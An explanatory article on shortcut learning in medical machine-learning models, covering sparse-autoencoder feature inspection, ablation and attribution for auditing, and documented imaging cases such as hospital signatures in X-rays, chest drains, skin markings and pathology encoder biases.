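# Finding Spurious Shortcuts in Models by Inspecting Their Learned Features

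## Shortcuts, confounders and dictionary features

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to base predictions on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. Such a model scores well on data that resembles its training data and fails when the cue no longer accompanies the answer. Medical models are prone to this problem because hospital records reflect how staff produced them as well as the patient's condition.

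A model might use a patient's discharge note to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Clinicians write this note at the end of a stay that included intensive care. It describes organ failure, drugs and plans for follow-up, but it also contains section headers, stock sentences, separators and other parts of the hospital's template. Mu and Chen (2026) warn in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* that these documentation artifacts (traces of how someone wrote the record rather than of the patient's state) can correlate with death simply because of local writing habits. For example, if a hospital used a longer form for its sickest patients, a model could identify those patients by the form, and its accuracy at that hospital would look excellent.

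In one proposed check, an auditor breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, finds which ones affect the prediction, and looks at whether any of those describe the paperwork rather than the patient. How useful this is for exposing shortcuts before a hospital deploys the model depends on how well each step works and on whether methods that take less work would have found the same shortcuts.

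### Why a good test score does not rule out a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on systematically different data. The word can also mean the cue the rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the builders want the model to judge.

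"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the toy example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new images with the same layout very well, but its accuracy falls to chance when the objects appear elsewhere, because it learned location and ignored shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all fit the training images equally well, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Test images from the same source can't show which of these rules the network learned. Test sets usually do come from the same source, because researchers split one dataset at random into training and test parts, so accidental regularities in the first also appear in the second.

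The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives several reasons why models learn the wrong rule even when the right one is available. Labels specify the answer but not how to reach it. A simple cue is often easier to learn than a complicated one. A spurious cue may also be less noisy than the real evidence. For example, a template header has the same wording every time, while clinicians describe heart failure in dozens of ways.

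The survey also distinguishes two sources of misleading correlations, using Waterbirds, a standard test case in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Some correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water backgrounds. Others come from how the data was collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Better sampling can remove the correlation with the signature, but a representative sample will still show waterbirds near water.

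Two measures of performance are common in this field, and a shortcut affects them differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model predicts death whenever the note uses the long template, regardless of the patient's condition. The table shows its results for 200 patients at the hospital that supplied its training data and 200 at another hospital, where the template is unrelated to the outcome.

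| | Model's accuracy in this group | Patients, training hospital | Patients, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died, long template | 100% | 90 | 50 |
| Died, short template | 0% | 10 | 50 |
| Survived, long template | 0% | 10 | 50 |
| Survived, short template | 100% | 90 | 50 |
| **Overall accuracy** | | 90% | 50% |
| **AUROC** | | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 0% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a random patient who died a higher score than a random survivor, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At the training hospital, the model ranks 81 per cent of such pairs correctly and ties on another 18 per cent, which gives 0.90. AUROC is popular for rare outcomes, where accuracy can be misleading. In Mu and Chen's data, about 1,830 of 49,832 notes precede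 a death, so a useless model that never predicts death is right 96 per cent of the time. But a high AUROC doesn't rule out reliance on the template, because a shortcut that predicts the label also ranks patients well.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by dividing patients by label and by shortcut. It can expose the template model's shortcut using only data from the first hospital. But somebody must have recorded which template each note used, and so must already have suspected the template. There must also be patients in the two middle rows.

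The last column represents external validation, which means testing a model on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data. Here the collapse in performance exposes the problem. However, external validation doesn't show why performance collapsed, and the model would have passed at a second hospital that used the same form in the same way.

### Shortcut and confounder

Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" as another word for a shortcut. In epidemiology, it has the narrower meaning of a common cause of the exposure and the outcome (Ikram, 2019, *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*). In the discharge-note case, the confounder would be the hospital, because it determines which template the staff use and, through the patients it admits, how many of them die. The template, which is the shortcut, therefore correlates with death although neither causes the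 other.

An older criterion counted any earlier variable associated with both exposure and outcome as a confounder. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that this fails because adjusting for some of these variables introduces bias where there was none. They define a confounder as a variable that precedes the exposure and belongs to some set of variables that is enough to remove the bias, where no smaller part of that set would be enough. This definition depends on what would happen under different exposures, which correlations alone cannot settle. An audit of a model's features may therefore find the template, but a strong correlation between an internal feature and death does not establish the hospital's admission policy, which is a fact about the world outside the note.

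Some shortcuts involve no confounder. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on an X-ray. An image model can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. The disease leads to the drain, so no third factor is needed to explain the correlation, but the model will still miss patients who have not yet been treated. For reasons like this, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping "shortcut" for the cue and "confounder" for its causal meaning.

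The term "perfect confounding" uses the looser sense of confounding and describes a training set in which the shortcut and the label always occur together. Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds like this, with 2,066 training birds, every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. The background predicts those labels as well as the bird does, and methods that rely on giving more weight to exceptions have none to use.

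### What a sparse autoencoder does

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, the input is represented by a vector of numbers called the activation, written h. A language model has one activation for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The individual entries of h are hard to interpret. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) review the usual explanation, called superposition, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. Under this explanation, a network represents many more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

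A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a short sum of items from a long learned list, the dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder E turns the activation into a code, z = E(h), with one number for each item in the dictionary and nearly all of those numbers zero. The decoder D rebuilds the activation from the code. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the two steps are

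z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

D(z) = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each d is a vector as long as h. The vector d_j is the decoder direction of item j: it fixes what the item contributes to the activation, and z_j fixes how much. A dictionary feature is one such item, with its direction and its strength on each input. Some papers call it a latent.

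Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small:

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a constant the researcher chooses. This penalty pushes most strengths to zero, but it also shrinks the useful ones. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the TopK variant, which keeps the k largest entries of the code, sets the others to zero, and needs no penalty. Mu and Chen's dictionaries for clinical text have 8,192 features, of which up to 64 can be active on any token.

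Suppose a two-dimensional activation h is (4, 4), the offset b is zero, and two features are active. The first responds to template separators and has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5, so it contributes (3, 4). The second responds to kidney failure and has direction (1, 0) and strength 0.9, so it contributes (0.9, 0). These add up to a reconstruction of (3.9, 4). The dictionary fails to capture the remaining (0.1, 0), so the squared error is 0.01.

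Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that the remainder, the part of each activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations they studied. A shortcut in the remainder has no feature for an auditor to inspect. The training loss also doesn't measure whether a feature means something to a person. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly and have no structure worth studying. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce interpretable features, but they have to check for them afterwards.

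### How a feature gets its description

Training produces features without names. To name a feature, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what the passages have in common. When there are thousands or millions of features, they have a language model do this, which is called automatic labelling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave their labelling model 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. They reported a cost of about 200 dollars per million features. To score each description, they gave only the description to a second model and had it predict which new snippets would activate the feature.

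Labels based only on the snippets with the strongest activations tended to be crisp but too narrow, because they missed what the feature does at ordinary strengths. Sampling snippets evenly across the whole range of activations sometimes produced labels too vague to be useful. A bad label can also score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every instance of "stop" still scored highly.

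A more basic difficulty for an audit is that a description built from activating text covers only when a feature is active, not what it changes in the model. Liu and Deng (2026) make this argument in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They treat a feature as a pair of components. The encoder weights determine which inputs activate it, and the decoder direction determines what it contributes to later layers. The two need not match. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that causes the model to produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. Likewise, a feature labelled "section separator" might have a large effect on predicted mortality or none, and its label would be the same in either case.

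### Encoding, reliance and ablation

A model encodes a cue if someone can read the cue from its activations. It relies on the cue if changing the cue would change its output. The usual test for encoding is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the cue from the activations. Sawant and Krejčí stress that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not how the model uses it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants. The model may represent an applicant's gender without basing the score on it, and an outside judge who sees gender mentioned in the résumé cannot tell whether the score depends on it.

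When the output is a linear function of the activation, s = w·h plus a constant, deleting feature j changes s by z_j(w·d_j). This change is zero whenever w is orthogonal to d_j. The template can then be fully readable from the model's activations and still have no influence on its predictions.

Ablation measures the influence directly. The auditor subtracts the feature's contribution, runs the rest of the model, and compares the outputs:

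effect of feature j = s(h) − s(h − z_j d_j)

Here s is normally the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Subtracting the contribution is the same as setting z_j to zero in the code and keeping the uncaptured remainder, so it removes nothing else.

Suppose the later layers turn the two-dimensional activation from before into a score by the rule s = 0.2h₁ + 0.1h₂ + 0.025h₂² − 1.2. At h = (4, 4) the score is 0.4, a predicted risk of death of about 60 per cent. Removing the separator feature's (3, 4) leaves (1, 0), which lowers the score to −1.0 and the risk to about 27 per cent, so the feature's effect on the score is 1.4. Removing the kidney-failure feature lowers the score by only 0.18. The model's high score for this note therefore comes mostly from the template.

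Exact ablation requires a new run of the later layers for each feature, which is slow with thousands of features and long documents. Attribution estimates the same effect from the gradient ∇s, the list of slopes of the score with respect to each entry of the activation:

A_j = z_j(∇s·d_j)

One forward and one backward pass give estimates for every feature, and the auditor sums each feature's estimates over the tokens to cover a whole note. In the example, the slopes at (4, 4) are 0.2 and 0.3, so the estimate is 5 × (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 1.8 for the separator feature. For the kidney feature it is 0.18. The 1.8 is too high because the slope flattens as the template's contribution shrinks, but the two features are in the right order. On 30 real notes, Mu and Chen also found that the estimates ranked features almost exactly as ablation did (a rank correlation of 0.976) but were off in size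 by 38 per cent on average. Marks and colleagues reduce the error by averaging the slopes at ten points between the ablated and the original activation, which here would lower the 1.8 to 1.36.

Both quantities concern a direction inside the model, while reliance, as defined above, concerns a cue in the note. They agree with reliance only to the extent that the direction represents the template and nothing else. If the direction also carries information about how ill the patient is, ablation removes that too, and the auditor attributes to the template an effect that is partly due to the illness.

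### The inspection procedure

Marks and colleagues combined these pieces into a method for text classifiers called SHIFT. It is attractive because users don't need to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand, as they do with worst-group accuracy, or find examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree. The method has four steps.

1. Train a dictionary on the model's activations, or take an existing one. The dictionary may have no feature for the shortcut, or may scatter it over many features, none of which looks like much.

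2. Rank the features by their effect on the output, using attribution over a set of inputs and exact ablation for the leading candidates. A shortcut spread thinly over dozens of features can sit far down such a list even if its total effect is large.

3. Judge, from the descriptions and the activating passages, which of the high-ranking features have no bearing on the task. The judge, whether a clinician or a language model, may trust a misleading label, or may dismiss as paperwork something that carries real information about the patient.

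4. Ablate the suspect features and see what happens to the predictions, then either report the shortcut or leave the features out for good, with some further training to repair the damage. Other features may carry the same cue, and further training on the same data can bring the reliance back. The test data also matter: if they still pair the long template with death, a successful removal may lower the score, because the shortcut was helping.

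## How shortcuts were found in medical imaging models

Researchers found many shortcuts in medical models before anyone looked for them among dictionary features, and the best-documented cases come from imaging. These cases set a standard for the newer method, which is worth the effort only if it finds shortcuts that older checks miss, or finds them sooner. The models in the early cases date from 2018 to 2021, so their accuracy is now only of historical interest, but researchers still use the same methods to work out what a model relies on.

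### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. They had 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted them as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

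The table gives the AUROC of each model on each set of test images.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the same images when the researchers tested each hospital separately. The pooled score can be higher because AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. Roughly 73 per cent of these pairs in the pooled set consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, because of how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A model that recognises the hospital can rank all of those pairs correctly without using any evidence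 from the lungs. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate at their hospital, which gave an AUROC of 0.861.

They then trained another network to identify the hospital from the X-ray. It was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH images, 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images and 95.59 per cent of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. Cropping out the corners would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

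This shows that the X-rays contain the hospital's identity, but a pneumonia model might not use it. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, but the rate at each hospital varied. With equal rates at both, the model scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images and 0.641 in Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, it scored 0.849 on the pooled images and 0.683 in Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease raised the model's score at the hospitals where that link held.

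The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, which makes the Indiana figures imprecise and limits what external validation could detect there. Each single-hospital model did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana, so someone who tested only there would have accepted both models.

Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't prevent shortcuts either. A network could perfectly distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). The researchers noticed why only when they looked through the images by hand. The emergency department used another manufacturer's machines, and the archive stored those images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. This difference is obvious when the two groups are compared,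 but nobody had thought to do that earlier. The study used a simulated screening task, and no hospital was using the models.

### Hip fractures and hospital routine

Several of the same researchers next studied a single health system, Mount Sinai. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3 per cent of which showed a fracture. For each image they also had five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the technician, the day of the week and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

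The X-ray predicted all 19 of these variables better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for the model of scanner and 0.79 for the priority mark, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself. A model given only the hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve that score.

The researchers then tested the same image model, unchanged, on a different selection of patients. For each X-ray with a fracture, they selected one without a fracture from a patient who was as similar as possible on the recorded variables. A model that detects fractures should still tell the two groups apart, but one that relies on the scanner or the patient's age should do worse, because both groups now have similar scanners and ages.

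| How the researchers chose the comparison patients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Researchers most often match on age and sex, as in the second row, and an audit that matched only on those would have found nothing wrong. Matching can expose only the variables that researchers have recorded and chosen to include.

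However, the model was weak. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised the network's output in ten numbers. This may have erased thin fracture lines, and there were only 572 fractures to learn from. The experiment therefore shows that a model can score respectably with no measurable ability to detect fractures, but it does not show that better models work the same way.

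The researchers repeated the test on a stronger model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. Its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model cropped the image to the hip joint and then processed it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its training data had about twice as many images and a fracture rate of 12 per cent. But the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, which also made the test easier to pass.

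Neither hip model was in clinical use in these experiments, but Badgeley and colleagues simulated how a doctor might use one. They combined the model's score with the patient's recorded details as if the two were independent evidence. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the details together. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen and then reads a score that already reflects the fall counts the same evidence twice.

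### COVID-19 and shortcuts that hospitals share

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any feature that identified the source therefore also identified the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design to see what such models learn. Their positive images were 408 X-rays that an online repository gathered from journal figures and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH collection. The resulting model did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

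DeGrave and colleagues expected a model trained on the Spanish data to do better, since the positive and negative images came from one region and one research team, but its performance dropped in the same way. They also considered explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler models generalised no better. Because some infected patients have no visible signs of the disease, the researchers also tried counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19, but the performance gap remained.

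To identify the cues, the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the image, its edges, or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

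A classifier might use only some of the differences that a generator reveals between two collections of images. DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited the X-rays directly. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The marker swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in positive X-rays, also raised the odds sharply. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the model relied on the cue, but not how much of its overall accuracy depended on it. Unlike ablation, however, this kind of edit changes the cue itself.

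The study's most important warning is that an external test can miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals. In both the American and Spanish images, networks could detect the patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If more men than women test positive at both hospitals, a model that detects sex will pass an external test partly for that reason. Zech and colleagues had described a similar risk with portable scanners, which hospitals everywhere use for patients who are too ill to move. A pneumonia model that relied on signs of a portable scanner might generalise well but give doctors little new information.

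DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is a rough estimate, because they showed that the shared cues were available to the models but did not measure how much accuracy came from them.

Other groups found the same pattern after removing the most obvious cues. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues cropped their X-rays to the lungs before training. Their model still scored 1.00 on images from familiar sources but 0.38 on images from new ones. The second score is worse than guessing, which suggests that source-specific cues led the model to wrong answers on the new data. A model trained only on Spanish data fell from 0.96 to 0.63. The researchers later adapted a model to new sources and used heat maps to see what it relied on, but the maps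 were inconclusive.

Cropping fails partly because some cues fill the whole image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, studied two such cues, contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its software. They took 46,894 X-rays of healthy chests, split them at random into two groups, and altered the contrast of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn only contrast, because neither group contained disease. They trained a second network on sharpness in the same way, and applied both "shortcut detectives" to COVID-19 datasets. Because the detectives were trained only on healthy chests, they should be able to separate infected from uninfected patients only if the two groups differ in contrast or sharpness.

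On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the sharpness detective scored 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, the scores stayed between 0.45 and 0.56. As a result, a COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx generalized poorly, scoring 1.00 on its own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 elsewhere. A model trained on patients from one hospital group over one period scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. The method can be used before anyone trains a diagnostic model, but each detective covers only one cue, which someone must already suspect.

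### Chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a research model that detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in the NIH X-rays with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors, noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was present. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

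Eighty per cent of the cases had a drain, so these cases largely determined the overall score. The model was least useful for them because a patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

This audit did not require a list of suspected shortcuts, but the radiologist may have had some idea of what to look for. Zech and colleagues had already written in 2018 that chest tubes were common in the NIH images of pneumothorax and that a model might learn to detect them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search. They grouped the positive test images by the activations they produced in the model's last layers, then compared the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. Chest tubes were present in 17 per cent of the high-error group and 84 per cent of the low-error group, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance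 of noticing the difference. The same search failed on a collection of bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both groups.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't by itself prove reliance on the drain, since doctors may be more likely to drain large collapses, which are also easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) strengthens the case. A similar automatic search also identified drains as a possible reason why pneumothorax models perform differently for men and women. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the significant difference in performance disappeared. The drain has since become a test case for repairing models through their internal features.

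### Ink and rulers in skin images

The skin-cancer cases are unusual because they involve models approved for sale. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma-recognition network approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, drew on the skin around them with a violet surgical marker, and photographed them again.

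When the photographs showed no ink, the network correctly classified 84.1 per cent of the harmless moles and raised 17 false alarms. When they showed ink, it correctly classified 45.8 per cent and raised 58. Cropping the ink out of the marked photographs reduced the false alarms to three. Heat maps also highlighted the ink. The researchers suggest that the training images of melanomas contained more ink than those of harmless moles. This is plausible if surgeons mark the lesions they plan to remove, but the researchers did not show it from the training data.

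Winkler, Sies and colleagues ran a similar test on Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial neural network, in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021). They added scale bars from six manufacturers, the small printed rulers that show a mole's size, to photographs of 130 lesions. Without a bar, the network correctly identified 87.9 per cent of the harmless moles. Four of the six bars reduced this to 43.9 per cent or less, and with the worst, the network flagged every harmless mole as a possible melanoma. The share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly.

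These experiments give some of the clearest evidence that models rely on a cue, because each lesion appears with and without it and nothing else about the patient changes. They also take few resources, but the researchers had to think of testing ink and rulers first, and in both cases they did so after the product had received approval.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories preserve, stain and scan these slices differently, which leaves a recognisable signature. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which hospital had submitted each slide. The slides came from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with contributions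 from many hospitals. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network that received only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the image networks' performance. Adjusting all slides to a common colour standard left the average above 0.85 for every cancer.

To find out how much this inflates reported accuracy, Howard and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the slides into training and test sets. The usual way puts slides from the same hospital in both sets. The alternative keeps each hospital's slides together, so every test slide comes from a hospital the model hasn't seen, as in external validation. Under the usual division, models could predict 56 characteristics, including mutations, tumour stage and survival. When hospitals were kept apart, performance fell for 51 of these characteristics,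 and 20 were no longer detectable. The results, which came from research models, cast doubt on many published claims that a network could predict a tumour's genetics from a slide.

A model can pick up a hospital's signature without having trained on medical images. In *Biased data, biased AI*, researchers used the activations of a network trained on non-medical photographs to identify the source of 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. They were right for 70 per cent of the slides, and for more than 86 per cent when they used a network of the same structure trained to classify the cancers in TCGA. The higher accuracy could mean that the hospital's signature helped the second network classify cancers, but training on tissue images of any kind might have had the same effect.

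### Whether current image encoders still carry these traces

Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large encoder already trained on a vast number of images, and train only a small classifier on its activations. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that more varied training data has reduced the traces of particular hospitals in some encoders but has not removed them from any tested so far.

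de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology encoders on 2,000 small tissue images covering five cancers and five medical centres. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar activations, and calculated

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) ÷ (neighbours from the same centre)

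with both counts summed over all images. A value above 1 means that similarity depends more on the cancer than on the centre. Only one encoder, Virchow2, passed this mark, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a probe could read the centre from its activations with 99.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for the cancer type.

The centre also affected predictions. De Jong and colleagues classified each image by the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When this method chose the wrong cancer with Phikon-v2's features, the closest neighbour with the wrong label came from the same centre as the image more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

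In a larger study, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues compared 20 encoders and found that none was fully robust. Encoders trained on more data tended to do better. Correcting both the slide colours and the activations did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

More recent attempts to retrain the encoders have gone further. They use the PathoROB benchmark, which *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes as covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), additional training raised the robustness score of every encoder tested. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.470 to 0.836, and the encoders as a group moved towards about 0.9. These scores come from different data than those of de Jong and colleagues, so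 the two sets are not comparable. Further training can therefore weaken the hospital's trace in such encoders, though the trace is still measurable afterwards.

A classifier does not necessarily rely on the trace of the medical centre that its encoder carries. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers use this trace by varying how strongly the diagnosis was associated with the centre in the training data. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two categories are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. The test slides always had a V of 0, so a classifier that had learned to rely on the centre would lose accuracy. Across six pathology encoders and four sets of slides, accuracy generally fell as V in the training data rose, and the drop was substantial for most combinations of encoder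 and slide set. Two encoders trained on both images and text, CONCH and KEEP, lost little accuracy on breast-cancer slides even when the association was strong. ComBat, a standard statistical correction for differences between centres, made results worse in 34 of 48 comparisons.

In the experiment, much of the danger came from the data used to train the final classifier. This may explain a more encouraging result in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*. In controlled tests on soft-tissue tumours, the encoders UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN performed fairly well with new stains and scanners, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. An encoder may capture plenty of information about the laboratory, but a classifier is unlikely to use it if the laboratory doesn't predict the diagnosis in the training data.

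General-purpose encoders for ordinary photographs have a similar problem. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) showed in *Invisible Shortcuts* that these encoders retain traces of the camera, its settings and the later processing of the file. They argue that this happens because subject and equipment are correlated in the training data. In one web-scale collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

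To test the explanation, the researchers recompressed photographs from ImageNet, a standard training set, with 22 different JPEG settings. They varied how often each object category received its own setting. When the settings were assigned at random, a probe could barely identify them from the trained network. As the link between category and setting grew stronger, the probe identified the settings more accurately. It also got better at detecting traces the researchers had not manipulated, such as the make of the camera.

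Researchers measured the effect on recognition by giving a test image the same JPEG setting as pictures of the same object, and then the same setting as pictures of other objects. A network that ignores compression would be equally accurate both times. The gap in accuracy grew with the strength of the link in training. Heavier random changes to colour and sharpness during training reduced the sensitivity, so these traces can also be weakened.

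People cannot see most of these traces, which makes it hard to find shortcuts by looking. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise breast tumours in MRI scans. They arranged the training data so that every image with a tumour came from a scanner of one magnetic strength and every image without a tumour came from a scanner of another. People cannot tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye. The networks reached 99 per cent accuracy on validation images with the same arrangement, but only 52 to 55 per cent on ordinary test images.

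Linking the tumours to ethnicity or menopausal status lowered test accuracy much less, to around 70 per cent, compared with 77 to 81 per cent for networks trained on a similar number of patients without a planted link. The experiment shows how easily a network can learn the scanner, but because perfect confounding is rare in practice, it doesn't measure how often this happens.

The difficult step in feature inspection is naming the feature. Suppose a dictionary had a feature for the scanner's magnetic strength, and it strongly affected the prediction. The images that activated it most would be breast scans with nothing obvious in common, so an auditor could identify it only by comparing its activity with a record of which scanner took each image.

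### Which methods found which shortcuts

Methods that did not require researchers to suspect a particular shortcut mostly produced leads. A fall in performance at another hospital, a cluster of errors or a bright patch on a saliency map showed researchers where to look, but a person still had to recognise the cue. Methods such as editing an image or changing the training data gave the best evidence that a model relied on a cue, but researchers had to name a cue or category first. Most of the convincing cases used both kinds of method.

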